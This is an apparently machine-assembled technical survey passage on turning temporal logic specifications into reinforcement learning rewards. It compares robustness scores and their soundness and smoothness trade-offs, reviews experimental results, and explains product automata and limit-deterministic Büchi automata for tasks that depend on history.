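In general, the score is final only when the episode ends. If scored after each step, the satisfying episode would get −1.80, −0.90, −0.40, 0.06 and 0.06. One more step, into C, would have made the score negative. The sign of the score can be settled before the episode ends, because a robot that has entered C can never get back to a positive score. If the formula has deadlines, there may be no score at first. *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Aksaray, Jones and colleagues, 2016) treats the score as undefined until the trajectory is long enough to decide the formula.

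The plain method therefore gives no reward during the episode and a reward of ρ at the end. In their arm experiment, Li and colleagues used a learning algorithm that can work with this terminal reward. It runs a batch of episodes and weights each one in proportion to exp(ρ/η), where the algorithm computes η from the batch. It then moves the policy's commands towards the weighted average. If η were 0.05, the satisfying trajectory above would get about nine times the weight of the shortcut. But each weight applies to every command in its episode, so the shortcut's good first move towards A gets the same low weight as its bad move into C. The algorithm can distinguish the two moves only by comparing the episode with many others.

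A designer could instead use the change in the score after each step as the reward. In the satisfying episode, the rewards would be 0.90, 0.50, 0.46 and 0, which add up to the final score minus the initial one. The learner would get feedback sooner, but the reward would not be Markovian. If the robot had passed 0.21 m outside A at step 1 and then continued as before, the same move into B at step 3 would give a reward of 0.19 instead of 0.46, even though the robot's positions before and after the move would be the same.

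Aksaray and colleagues point out that the best action also depends on the time left. Suppose the task is to bring x above 3 at some point before a deadline, and x is now 2. With one step left, the controller has to head straight for the region above 3, but with plenty of time it may do better to move away first and come back. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state, needs a reward after every action and a state that contains everything relevant to the choice. Aksaray and colleagues therefore added recent history to the state and approximated the objective by a sum of single-step rewards.

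### Maximising the average

Noise makes the score random, and reinforcement learning maximises its expected value. Suppose a bold policy scores +10 in half of its episodes and −1 in the other half, while a cautious policy always scores +0.5. The expected scores are 4.5 and 0.5, so the learner will choose the bold policy, even though it satisfies the formula only half the time and the cautious policy always satisfies it.

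Bozkurt and colleagues maximise the probability of satisfying the specification instead of expected robustness. Their reason is that optimising expected robustness may favour policies that score very high on a few trajectories but often violate the specification. They report expected robustness only as an additional measure.

Large negative scores can also distort the choice between policies. In the running example, suppose one policy completes the task with a score of 0.05 in 90% of episodes and stalls 1 m short of B in the rest, where it scores −1. Its expected score is 0.9 × 0.05 − 0.1 × 1 = −0.055. Another policy always passes 1 cm outside A and then goes to B, so it scores −0.01. The second policy has the higher expected robustness even though it never satisfies the formula.

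Soundness doesn't prevent this, because it concerns the sign of each score, not the average. A positive average proves only that the policy sometimes succeeds. If no trajectory can score above U, then a policy with expected score m > 0 must satisfy the formula with probability at least m/U, because violations add nothing positive to the average. In the running example U is 0.2, so an expected score of 0.15 guarantees a probability of at least 75%. For the cautious policy, with U = 10, the bound is only 5%, although the true probability is 100%.

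Expected robustness is useful as an objective because it guides the learner before its first success. Jones, Aksaray and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning*, note that if no policy can satisfy the formula, all policies have satisfaction probability 0 and the learner may return any of them. Maximising expected robustness still produces a policy that comes as close as possible to satisfying it on average. They also prove that for certain systems and "eventually" formulas, the policy with the highest expected robustness also has the highest satisfaction probability. They assume, among other things, that the state space can be divided into cells so that the sequence of cells a robot visits determines whether it satisfies the formula inside "eventually".

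That result can't extend to all systems, since the bold and cautious policies could both be attempting an "eventually" task. The bold one might aim for the centre of a large region and often miss it, while the cautious one steps just inside the edge.

Jones and colleagues report that, in two simulated navigation tasks with few training episodes, maximising robustness did better than maximising satisfaction probability on both measures. With unlimited training, maximising satisfaction probability would do at least as well on that measure, so the advantage must come from faster learning. It therefore doesn't contradict the objection from Bozkurt and colleagues, which is about the policy that training eventually reaches.

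*Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses an objective between the two, maximising the probability that the score is at least some δ above zero. The paper does this for robustness in time, but the same objective works for margins in space. With δ = 0.3, the cautious policy is better because it reaches δ 100% of the time and the bold policy only 50%, and scoring further above δ adds nothing. With δ = 1, the bold policy is better, by 50% to 0%, so the designer has to decide how much margin the task needs. The learner also loses the guidance that Jones and colleagues value, since a robot that misses A by 1 cm now gets the same reward as one that never moves.

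## Which other scores have been proposed, and what do they trade away?

The standard robustness score depends on one margin at one moment, so a learner gets no reward for improving any other margin. Suppose a robot has to visit three places in one episode, in any order, and at first misses each by 0.6 m. After training, it still misses one place by 0.6 m, but it misses another by only 0.1 m and gets 0.1 m inside the third. Its score is still −0.6 because its largest miss is still 0.6 m.

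The standard score takes the minimum or maximum of several margins, so it can hide changes in the others. Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020) call this the shadowing problem in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) points out a similar problem over time, where the score can't distinguish one brief violation from repeated ones. Researchers have tried to fix this by replacing the minimum and maximum with functions that depend on all the margins.

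### Smoothing the minimum

The minimum also has kinks, which occur where the smallest margin changes from one part of the formula to another. They cause trouble for methods that improve a trajectory by following the slope of its score. The log-sum-exp approximation removes them:

min(ρ₁, …, ρₘ) ≈ −(1/β) ln(e^(−βρ₁) + … + e^(−βρₘ))

max(ρ₁, …, ρₘ) ≈ (1/β) ln(e^(βρ₁) + … + e^(βρₘ))

The smooth minimum is at most ln(m)/β below the true minimum, and the smooth maximum is at most ln(m)/β above the true maximum. The designer has to choose β. Li and colleagues, who used this approximation in their policy search method, note that β trades differentiability against accuracy.

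The approximation is smooth but not sound. If a robot waits 5 cm outside region A for five steps, the true score of "eventually *a*" is −0.05. With β = 10, the smooth score is −0.05 + ln(5)/10 = 0.11, which is positive although the robot never entered A. Over the 1,200 steps of a one-minute episode at 20 Hz, the error can reach 0.71 m. Keeping it below 1 cm requires a β of at least 709, which makes the kinks nearly as sharp as they were in the original score.

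*A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020) partly restores soundness by using a smooth maximum that never exceeds the true one. A positive score proves that the trajectory satisfies the formula, but a satisfying trajectory can still get a negative score. The designer has to set two parameters, one for the smooth minimum and one for the smooth maximum. *Smooth Robustness Measures for Symbolic Control Via Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) offers two smooth minimums and two smooth maximums, so the designer also has to choose one of each.

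### Averages and sums

Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, replaced the minimum and maximum with averages. Their score, AGM, first scales all margins η to lie between −1 and 1. The score of "and" then depends on whether all n parts hold:

- If every ηᵢ is positive, the score is ((1 + η₁) · … · (1 + ηₙ))^(1/n) − 1.
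- Otherwise, it is the sum of the negative ηᵢ divided by n.

"Always" applies the "and" rule to the steps of the trajectory. "Or" and "eventually" reverse it, so if any part holds, the score is the sum of the positive values divided by n. AGM is sound because positive values can't offset a negative one in an "and". *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) extends the score to continuous time and proves soundness there too. AGM has no smoothing parameter, but the designer has to choose the scaling ranges. It is smooth except where a part of the formula changes between true and false.

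In *Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with Smooth Cumulative Quantitative Semantics* (2019), Haghighi, Mehdipour and colleagues add up margins over time instead. They keep separate totals for the parts of the signal that satisfy the formula and the parts that violate it, because the two would otherwise cancel out. In their example, a signal has to be between 1 and 3 at some point in the first 10 steps. Two signals reach the middle of the range, so both have a standard score of 1. The positive cumulative score is 2.5 for one and 7.5 for the other, which gets there sooner and stays longer.

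A positive cumulative score shows that the formula holds, but the smooth version loses this guarantee because it replaces max(0, x) with ln(1 + e^(βx))/β, which is above zero for every x. The designer also has to set β. Taking twice as many samples of the same movement roughly doubles the total.

Haghighi and colleagues think it is desirable to reward early arrival and long stays. But "eventually *a*" requires only one visit, and a robot that has to go to A and then to B gets extra reward for lingering in A. Varnai and Dimarogonas similarly object that AGM favors satisfying conditions sooner and for longer, which the designer may not want.

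### The same trajectory under two scores

The running example, F(a ∧ F b) ∧ G ¬c, shows how much the choice of score matters. The calculations use the satisfying trajectory and the shortcut from the previous section. The AGM calculation halves every margin to bring it into the range from −1 to 1, and treats the margin for box B as a single number.

On the satisfying trajectory, the halved margins for *b* are positive only at the last two steps, at 0.05 and 0.10. At step 1, four steps remain, so F b scores (0.05 + 0.10)/4 = 0.0375. Combining this with *a*'s halved margin of 0.03 gives √(1.03 × 1.0375) − 1 = 0.034. No other step has a positive score for a ∧ F b, so the outer F divides 0.034 by five and gets 0.007. G ¬c scores 0.32, and the whole formula scores √(1.007 × 1.32) − 1 = 0.15.

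With log-sum-exp and β = 10, the first half of the formula scores 0.04 and G ¬c scores 0.29. Their smooth minimum is 0.03.

| Trajectory | Standard | Log-sum-exp, β = 10 | Log-sum-exp, β = 5 | AGM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits A and B, avoids C | 0.06 | 0.03 | −0.06 | 0.15 |
| Shortcut through C | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.18 | −0.003 |

At β = 5, log-sum-exp gives the satisfying trajectory a negative score. AGM gets both signs right, but the sizes of its scores are hard to interpret. Most of the satisfying trajectory's 0.15 comes from staying away from C, while the visit to A counts for little because "eventually" averages over all five steps. The violation also counts for little. Moving the robot's shortcut from just inside C to just outside would make the score jump from about 0 to about 0.13.

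### Properties that conflict

Varnai and Dimarogonas asked which properties a score for "and" should have if its purpose is to help a learner. Besides soundness, they list five:

- Combining equal margins should give back that margin (idempotence), and the order of the parts shouldn't matter.
- The score should be continuous, and smooth wherever one part has the smallest margin on its own.
- If all parts are equal and nonzero, raising any one of them should raise the score. They call this shadow-lifting.
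- The score should lie between the smallest and largest margin.
- Multiplying all margins by a positive number should multiply the score by the same number.

They also prove that no score can be sound, idempotent and smooth everywhere. When one of two parts has margin 0 and the other has a positive margin, the score must be 0 by continuity, because it changes sign when the first margin does. So if both margins start at 0 and only one rises, the score stays at 0. If the score is smooth, its slope when both margins rise together is the sum of the two separate slopes, which is also 0. But idempotence requires a slope of 1, because two margins of 0.01 must give a score of 0.01.

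Their own score accepts a few kinks. Let m be the smallest margin, and let uᵢ = (ρᵢ − m)/m:

- If m > 0, the score is Σ ρᵢ e^(−νuᵢ) / Σ e^(−νuᵢ).
- If m < 0, it is Σ m e^(uᵢ) e^(νuᵢ) / Σ e^(νuᵢ).
- If m = 0, it is 0.

Each is a weighted average in which the smallest margin has the most weight. When m is negative, the formula first turns every margin into a negative number, which keeps the score sound. The score approaches the minimum as the designer increases ν. *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet* (2025) uses a score of this general kind that is sound and differentiable almost everywhere.

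Varnai and Dimarogonas's score has all the properties on their list, but they show that any score with these properties must sometimes fall when a margin improves. If one margin stays at −1 while the other rises from −1, the score must first rise and then fall back towards −1.

Singh and Saha (2022), in *STL-Based Synthesis of Feedback Controllers Using Reinforcement Learning*, made the opposite choice and gave up soundness to get a smooth score. They expanded the work in *Reward Generation for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Formal Specifications* (2025). With δ as the difference between the largest and smallest margin, their score for "and" is

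(ρ₁ + … + ρₙ − δ · erf(μδ)) / n

where erf is the Gaussian error function, which rises from 0 towards 1. The score is the average margin minus a penalty for unequal margins. They also smooth δ itself with log-sum-exp, so the designer has to set μ and a second parameter, η.

Here is how each rule scores the robot with three places to visit:

| Score for "and" | All missed by 0.6 | −0.6, −0.5, −0.4 | −0.6, −0.1, 0.1 | Sound? | Smooth? |
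|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | −0.60 | −0.60 | −0.60 | yes | no |
| Log-sum-exp, β = 10 | −0.71 | −0.64 | −0.60 | no | yes |
| AGM | −0.60 | −0.50 | −0.23 | yes | no, it can jump |
| Varnai and Dimarogonas, ν = 3 | −0.60 | −0.54 | −0.56 | yes | except at ties for the smallest margin |
| Singh and Saha, μ = 0.3 | −0.60 | −0.50 | −0.25 | no | yes |

Varnai and Dimarogonas's score drops from the second stage to the third, although the robot improved. AGM and the score by Singh and Saha reward the progress most clearly.

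Singh and Saha argue that a reward doesn't need to be sound, because a learner can still reach good behaviour when the specification is too strict to satisfy and every score is negative. This is a fair point about the sign, but an unsound score can also rank a behaviour that violates the specification above one that satisfies it. In their example, a simulated one-legged robot, Hopper, has margins of −0.44 for forward movement, 0.52 for height and 0.90 for body angle. With μ = 0.3, their rule for "and" gives a score of 0.13, even though the robot violates the forward movement requirement. A robot that meets all three requirements with a margin of 0.05 scores only 0.05.

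The problem is worse for "always", because the penalty is divided by the number of steps. If a condition holds with margin 1 at 19 steps and fails with margin −1 at one step, "always" scores 0.84. "Eventually" scores 0.96 on the same steps, so the two operators compute almost the same average.

Singh and Saha also overstate the need for smoothness when they say that reinforcement learning relies on reward gradients. The policy update in their paper multiplies the gradient of the policy by an estimate of future reward, and does not differentiate the score. A smooth reward may still be easier for a neural network to predict.

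### Scores at every step

With any of these rules, the learner may still get only one reward per episode. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh, in *Structured Reward Shaping using Signal Temporal Logic specifications*, instead give a reward at each step, based on a short window of the trajectory. For a formula G φ or F φ, the reward at step t is the score of the inner formula φ, computed from t to the end of the window. The learner has to wait only until the window is complete, and the designer sets the window's length.

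This method drops the outer operator, so "always φ" and "eventually φ" produce identical rewards. The learner then adds the rewards up, which doesn't correspond to either operator. Suppose a robot has to stay out of C for four steps and can take one of two routes:

| Route | Margins for ¬c | Standard score of G ¬c | Sum of per-step scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes around C | 0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
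| Cuts through the edge of C | 0.5, −0.1, 0.9, 1.5 | −0.1 | 2.8 |

The second route violates the formula but gets more than twice the reward, because it takes the robot away from C sooner. The sum can also rank routes wrongly for "eventually *a*". A robot with margins of −0.4, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.1 never reaches A and gets −0.7. A robot that takes a detour and then enters A, with margins of −0.4, −0.5, −0.3 and 0.1, gets −1.1.

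Other researchers keep the score tied to the full formula. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues compute an interval that must contain the final score, however the episode continues. For example, if the smallest margin for ¬c so far is 0.35, the final score for G ¬c can't exceed 0.35. In *Ro-To-Go! Robust Reactive Control with Signal Temporal Logic*, Ilyes, Brudermüller and colleagues (2025) score only the remaining trajectory against what is left of the formula. They report that a controller that plans ahead with a model performed better in simulation with this score than with standard robustness.

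### What the experiments found

Varnai and Dimarogonas tested their score on a simulated point robot with a top speed of 1. It had to keep returning to two circular regions of radius 0.2, so that from any moment in the first 6 seconds it would visit both within the next 4. It also had to use little energy. The learning algorithm repeatedly varied the robot's commands and moved towards the better ones. In some runs, a feedback controller guided the robot towards the regions. The table gives the share of 25 runs that found a feasible solution:

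| Score | No guidance | Weak guidance | Strong guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| AGM | 48% | 28% | 92% |
| Varnai and Dimarogonas | 60% | 100% | 100% |

Runs with the new score satisfied the task 20–25% faster than runs with the standard one, but the convergence curves include only successful runs. Without guidance, 21 runs succeeded with the standard score and 15 with the new one, a gap that could be due to chance with so few runs. Varnai and Dimarogonas suspect that AGM did badly because its jumps didn't suit the algorithm and because it rewards large improvements in one part too much. These results come from one small task, so they are weak evidence about robots in general.

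Balakrishnan and Deshmukh compared their per-step reward with conventional rewards on two simulated tasks. In cart pole, the conventional reward was +1 for each step with the pole within 12° of vertical and the cart within 2 units of the centre, and −10 otherwise. They observed that policies trained this way let the cart drift slowly. Their formula required the pole to stay within 2° and the cart within 0.5 units, with the cart's speed eventually dropping below 0.01. In episodes of at most 500 steps, the learner using their reward with a 15-step window kept the pole up longer early in training than the learner using the conventional reward.

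The second task was to fly a quadrotor to a random point. The conventional reward was a weighted sum of four errors, with hand-tuned coefficients between 0.0002 and 0.004. The formula required the quadrotor to get within 5 cm of the goal within 5 seconds, while turning at no more than 5° per second. But the window was 100 steps of 5 milliseconds, so it covered only half a second of the 5-second deadline. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh report faster learning and a higher normalised reward. Since each learner was measured on its own reward, these results don't show which one reached the goal more often. The paper gives learning curves for both tasks, but no satisfaction rates.

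Singh and Saha ran the largest comparison, on six simulated robots that had to move forward. For the Hopper, the formula required a speed above 0.5 at some point in each 15-step window, a height above 0.7 and a body angle below 1 radian. They trained with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for continuous control, and used the score as a reward at every step. They then tested each policy with 100 random seeds. The table gives the mean distance covered, in metres. "Softmax" is their name for Varnai and Dimarogonas's score:

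| Robot | Standard | AGM | Log-sum-exp | Softmax | Singh and Saha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 307.7 | 406.3 | 111.9 | 471.3 | 541.9 |
| Hopper | 12.1 | 12.7 | 0.0 | 14.0 | 17.3 |
| Ant | 35.0 | 40.0 | 0.3 | 38.6 | 85.0 |
| Walker | 8.6 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −4.5 | 18.7 |
| Swimmer | −1.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 7.2 |
| Humanoid | 6.7 | 18.4 | 2.3 | 7.9 | 26.8 |

Policies trained with their score achieved the longest distance for every robot, and they met the safety requirements in at least 99 of 100 tests for the five robots that had such requirements. This is good evidence that an unsound score can train useful policies, but weaker evidence that their score is better than the others.

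The comparison favoured their score because they chose its parameters, μ = 0.3 and η = 300, after testing different values, but took the other scores' parameters from earlier papers. Log-sum-exp was therefore run with β = 1, so its error over a 20-step window can be about 3, several times the Hopper's height margin. They also plot an AGM value of −2.01, although AGM can't go below −1, so their version may differ from the published one.

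Results also varied between training runs. In a separate test of longer training, a HalfCheetah policy trained with the same score for the same million steps covered only 416 m, less than the 471 m for Softmax.

Finally, the formulas don't specify distance. Singh and Saha also measured each policy's average standard robustness, which is closer to what the formulas require. On this measure, policies trained with the standard score did better than those trained with Singh and Saha's score for Ant, Walker and Humanoid, equally well for Swimmer, and worse for HalfCheetah and Hopper. The Swimmer trained with the standard score had a positive average score even though it finished 1.6 m behind its starting point, because its formula requires only a brief burst of forward speed in each window.

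Singh and Saha also varied the forward threshold in the Hopper's formula, using their own score and slightly shorter windows. With thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5, the robot covered 15.9 m and 20.7 m and was safe in every test. With thresholds of 1 and 2, it covered no distance and failed the safety requirement every time. They attribute this to the robot jumping too fast and falling, but a robot that jumped forward should have covered some distance. It may have learned to fall immediately. In the usual version of this benchmark, a fall ends the episode, so if every step has a negative score, the policy gets the highest total by falling at once. In that case, the sign of the score does matter, even for a learner that only maximises the total.

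## How does a product automaton make a history-dependent reward Markovian?

A robustness score generally isn't a Markovian reward, because it depends on the whole trajectory. The automaton method starts from an LTL formula and avoids this problem by adding memory to the state.

The running example, F(a ∧ F b) ∧ G ¬c, shows why memory matters. Suppose walls leave only a narrow corridor between A and B, and the robot starts at the midpoint, M. It must first turn towards A, then continue towards B when it returns to M. A memoryless policy chooses its action from the current position alone. If it always turns the same way at M, the robot visits only one region, and if it turns at random, the robot may go back and forth many times before visiting A and then B.

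No reward based on position and action alone can make the correct behaviour the single best one. When the robot is first at M, it can drive straight to B or detour through A. When it returns to M, it has the same two options with the same future rewards. If the detour is worth more the first time, it is worth more every time, so the robot never goes to B. Otherwise, driving straight to B is at least as good from the start. The reward for this task must therefore depend on whether the robot has already visited A, which makes it non-Markovian.

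On an open floor, a memoryless policy may succeed because the route from (0, 0) through A to B never passes the same point twice. But if noise pushes the robot past A, into the area where the policy steers towards B, the robot will miss A.

*Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate, 2023) shows the problem in a version of Pacman. The player had to eat two pieces of food in either order without being caught by a ghost. Standard Q-learning, which was rewarded for completing the task but had no memory of the food already eaten, found no policy that could win. With an automaton as memory, it learned a policy with an estimated 29% chance of winning from a starting position chosen to be difficult.

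### The automaton as memory

An automaton for the running example needs only four states. The table's second column gives the part of the formula the robot still has to satisfy, and its last four columns give the next state for each label.

| State | What remains | ∅ | {a} | {b} | {c} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q₀ | F(a ∧ F b) ∧ G ¬c | q₀ | q₁ | q₀ | q₃ |
| q₁ | F b ∧ G ¬c | q₁ | q₁ | q₂ | q₃ |
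| q₂ | G ¬c | q₂ | q₂ | q₂ | q₃ |
| q₃ | false | q₃ | q₃ | q₃ | q₃ |

The automaton starts in q₀. A visit to B leaves it there, because B doesn't count before A. The accepting state is q₂, and q₃ is a dead end that records a visit to C.

Rewriting a formula after each label in this way is called formula progression. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) uses a recent family of translations that attach such formulas to every state, whereas older translations just numbered the states.

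The product MDP combines the robot and the automaton. Its state is a pair (s, q), where s is the robot's state and q the automaton's. If the robot executes command u, the pair changes in two steps:

- The robot moves to a new state s′, with the same probabilities as before.
- The automaton moves to q′ = δ(q, L(s′)), where L is the labeling function and δ is the transition table above.

A simple reward is 1 for every step that ends in q₂ and 0 for all others. Here are three trajectories with the automaton state after each step:

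| Step | Visits A, then B | State | Passes beside A | State | Cuts through C | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | q₀ | (0, 0) | q₀ | (0, 0) | q₀ |
| 1 | (0.9, 0.1) | q₁ | (0.9, 0.5) | q₀ | (0.9, 0.1) | q₁ |
| 2 | (1.4, 0.6) | q₁ | (1.4, 0.6) | q₀ | (1.6, 0.2) | q₃ |
| 3 | (1.9, 0.9) | q₂ | (1.9, 0.9) | q₀ | (1.9, 0.9) | q₃ |
| 4 | (2.0, 1.0) | q₂ | (2.0, 1.0) | q₀ | (2.0, 1.0) | q₃ |

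The robot that visits A gets a reward of 1 at steps 3 and 4, and the other two get nothing. At step 3, the robot that visited A and the one that passed beside it make the same move, from (1.4, 0.6) to (1.9, 0.9), but only the first gets a reward. If the state is only the robot's position, the reward therefore depends on the past. In the product MDP, the two robots are in different states, (s, q₁) and (s, q₀), so the current state and action are enough to determine the reward.

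The policy can also be memoryless again, because it chooses its action based on the pair. In the corridor, it turns towards A at (M, q₀) and towards B at (M, q₁). *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) states the general result for finite MDPs. A memoryless policy on the product that maximizes the probability of meeting the automaton's acceptance condition also maximizes the probability of satisfying the formula when the robot follows it with the automaton state as its memory. This result does not establish whether a discounted reward leads the learner to such a policy.

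The software can store the current automaton state, compute the label after each step and look up the next state, so it never has to build the product. Hasanbeig and colleagues use the label of the state the robot enters, as above, while Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues use the label of the state it leaves, which puts the automaton one step behind. Using only the labels of entered states skips the label of the starting position. A robot that starts inside A would then have to leave and come back, unless the designer processes the first label separately.

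### Finite automata and recurring duties

For finite traces, an ordinary finite automaton is enough. It accepts a trace if the run ends in an accepting state, so the four-state automaton accepts every episode that ends in q₂. Every formula in the finite-trace logic LTLf can be translated into such an automaton. A finite automaton also works on infinite sequences for formulas that a finite prefix can confirm, such as F(a ∧ F b), because the software can stop as soon as the formula is satisfied.

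Recurring tasks on infinite sequences need a different acceptance condition. For example, G F hall requires the robot to keep coming back to the hall. Whatever the robot has done so far, it may later stop visiting the hall or keep returning forever, so the state reached after a finite run can't determine whether the task is satisfied. A Büchi automaton accepts an infinite run if it visits accepting states infinitely often. Two states are enough for G F hall, with the automaton in the accepting state whenever the robot is in the hall and in the other state whenever it is elsewhere.

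Formula progression alone can't track such recurring tasks. As Abate and colleagues point out, G F hall always progresses to itself, whether or not the robot has just visited the hall. Their automata therefore keep a second formula for the current round, here F hall. Each visit to the hall satisfies this second formula, produces an acceptance signal and resets the formula for the next round.

The running example also needs the Büchi condition if the robot operates forever, because a visit to C could violate G ¬c at any time. The same four states are still enough, because a run visits q₂ infinitely often only if the robot has completed the sequence and never enters C.

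### Committing to a guess

Deterministic Büchi automata, in which each label leads to exactly one next state, can't express every LTL formula, as *From LTL and Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata to Deterministic Parity Automata* (2017) notes. The standard example is F G a, which requires the robot to eventually enter A and stay there forever. Suppose a deterministic Büchi automaton accepted exactly the sequences that satisfy this formula. If the robot stays in A, the run must eventually reach an accepting state. Now let the robot leave A for one step, then return and stay until the run reaches an accepting state again. If the robot repeats this forever, the run visits accepting states infinitely often, so the automaton accepts even though the robot keeps leaving A, which violates the formula.

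A nondeterministic automaton, which sometimes allows a choice of next state, can express the formula by including a guess about when the robot has entered A for good. In a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton (LDBA), such choices can occur only before the run enters the accepting part. *One Theorem to Rule Them All* (2018) describes acceptance as a jump from one part to the other, after which the run has to stay in the deterministic part. For F G a, the LDBA has three states:

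- A waiting state, where it stays whatever the label is. From here it can jump at any time to the next state.
- An accepting state, where it stays as long as the robot is in A.
- A dead end, which it enters if the robot leaves A after the jump.

In the product MDP, the jump becomes an extra action, called an ε-action. It changes the automaton state from q to q′ with probability 1 and leaves the robot where it is. Choosing it commits the learner to the guess that the robot will stay in A from then on.

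Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues give an example with two guesses, F G a ∨ F G b. One ε-action commits the learner to staying in A and the other to staying in B. The learner can't take back a wrong guess within an episode but can choose differently in the next one. If the learner commits to B while the robot is still in A, the run fails immediately, even if the robot then goes to B and stays there, which satisfies the formula. This doesn't lower the highest achievable probability, because another policy can make the same movements and commit after arriving.

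Some LDBAs do cause a loss, because they require guesses about chance events. For example, a formula might be satisfied whether a coin lands heads or tails, while the automaton has one jump for heads and another for tails. The learner has to jump before the toss, so the automaton rejects half of the runs even though they all satisfy the formula. Abate and colleagues call an automaton "good-for-MDPs" if the learner can make its choices without such a loss. They say that the standard translations from LTL to LDBAs produce such automata.

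Deterministic Rabin automata have no nondeterministic choices and can express every LTL formula. Their acceptance condition lists pairs of state sets, and a run is accepted if, for at least one pair, it visits the first set infinitely often and the second only finitely often. Abate and colleagues prefer LDBAs because a Büchi condition can be turned into a reward that is maximized when the probability of satisfying the formula is highest. They say this is impossible for Rabin conditions.

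### How large the automaton gets

Visiting ten places in a fixed order takes 11 automaton states, one for each number of places already visited. If the order is free, the formula F p₁ ∧ … ∧ F p₁₀ is just as easy to write, but the automaton needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, one for each set of places already visited. A region to avoid adds only one state, for failure.

For a formula with n temporal operators and no "until" inside an "always", Hasanbeig and colleagues cite a bound of 2^O(n) states for their type of LDBA, where O(n) grows at most in proportion to n. An equivalent Rabin automaton can need 2^(2^O(n)) states. Ignoring constants, five operators would give 32 states for the LDBA and about 4.3 billion for the Rabin automaton. For LTL as a whole, the worst case is doubly exponential for both.

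The software can save memory by creating automaton states only when the robot reaches them. In an episode that visits the ten places in some order, the robot passes through only 11 of the 1,024 states. Lidell and Piterman (2026), in *New Translations From LTL with Past to LDBA and DPA*, extend this technique to formulas that refer to the past. If O a means "a is true now or was true at some earlier step", the running example becomes F(b ∧ O a) ∧ G ¬c, whose first part means "eventually be in B having been in A". Formulas with past operators can be exponentially shorter than equivalent ones without them. Even when states are created on demand, the learner still has to find out what to do in every automaton state it may encounter.

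### Continuous states and one controller per automaton state

If the robot's state is continuous, the product state combines real numbers with a discrete mode. In the running example, the product is like four copies of the floor plan, one for each automaton state. The robot moves continuously within the q₀ copy until it enters A, then continues from the same position in the q₁ copy.

A learner can't store a separate value for each of infinitely many positions, and dividing the state into cells quickly becomes impractical. With ten intervals for each of the 21 numbers in the toaster robot's state, a table would need 10²¹ cells for every automaton state. Neural networks can estimate values for positions the robot has never visited, but they have to handle the jumps between modes. Two robots at the same position may have to move in opposite directions because their automaton states differ.

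Hasanbeig and colleagues found that a single network performed poorly when given the automaton state as an extra input. They think such a network treats automaton states as similar when they aren't. For example, if the input is the state's number, q₁ is halfway between q₀ and q₂.

For continuous actions, they therefore train a separate module for each automaton state, using the standard deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) algorithm. Each module has an actor network that outputs the robot's command and a critic network that estimates the return. It also has slowly updated copies of both networks and its own store of past experience. In the running example, the q₀ module would learn to drive to A, the q₁ module to drive to B, and the q₂ module to stay out of C.

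When the robot enters A, the q₀ critic learns from the q₁ critic's estimate of the return from that position. This lets the q₀ module learn to enter A on the side from which B is easier to reach, instead of taking the shortest way in.

A generalised LDBA handles formulas with several recurring tasks. It has several accepting sets and accepts a run that visits each of them infinitely often. The formula G F a ∧ G F b ∧ G ¬c, which tells a robot to patrol A and B and avoid C, has one accepting set for visits to A and another for visits to B. The reward depends on a list of accepting sets still to visit, called the accepting frontier. The robot gets a reward only for reaching a set on the list, and that set is then removed. When the robot reaches the last set on the list, the list is refilled with all the other sets. A robot that visits A, A, B, B and A in that order gets rewards for the first,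 third and fifth visits, so it can't earn more by returning to A repeatedly.

Hasanbeig and colleagues tested the method on a simulated cart-pole, where the cart had to keep moving between two regions without dropping the pole, and on Mars rover tasks with continuous positions. They report the number of episodes until learning converged, averaged over ten trials:

| Task | Actions | LDBA states | Episodes with LDBA | Episodes with Rabin automaton |
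|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rover 1 | 5 choices | 3 | 50 | 170 |
| Rover 2 | 5 choices | 3 | 50 | 150 |
| Rover 3 | continuous | 3 | 1,000 | 3,800 |
| Rover 4 | continuous | 3 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Rover 5 | continuous | 13 | 17,000 | timed out |
| Cart-pole | continuous | 4 | 100 | 420 |

Learning took roughly three to four times as many episodes with the Rabin automata. But the results table gives no satisfaction probabilities for the tasks with continuous actions, so convergence doesn't show how often the final policies satisfied their formulas. Separate modules also add many networks. In Rover 5, each of the 13 automaton states had four, so the learner had to train or update 52.

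In finite environments, a model checker computed the true maximum probability of satisfying the specification. Most learned estimates were within about five percentage points of it. In two grid worlds where the robot had to visit four regions in order on slippery ground, the estimates were 13 and 24 points too low.

Hasanbeig and colleagues prove that with a discount factor close enough to 1, an optimal policy on the product also maximizes the probability of satisfying the specification. They acknowledge that neural networks aren't guaranteed to find an optimal policy. The proof also assumes a reward of exactly 0 outside the frontier, while the neural-network version adds a small random amount to every reward to help training.

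### Remembering which sets the robot has visited

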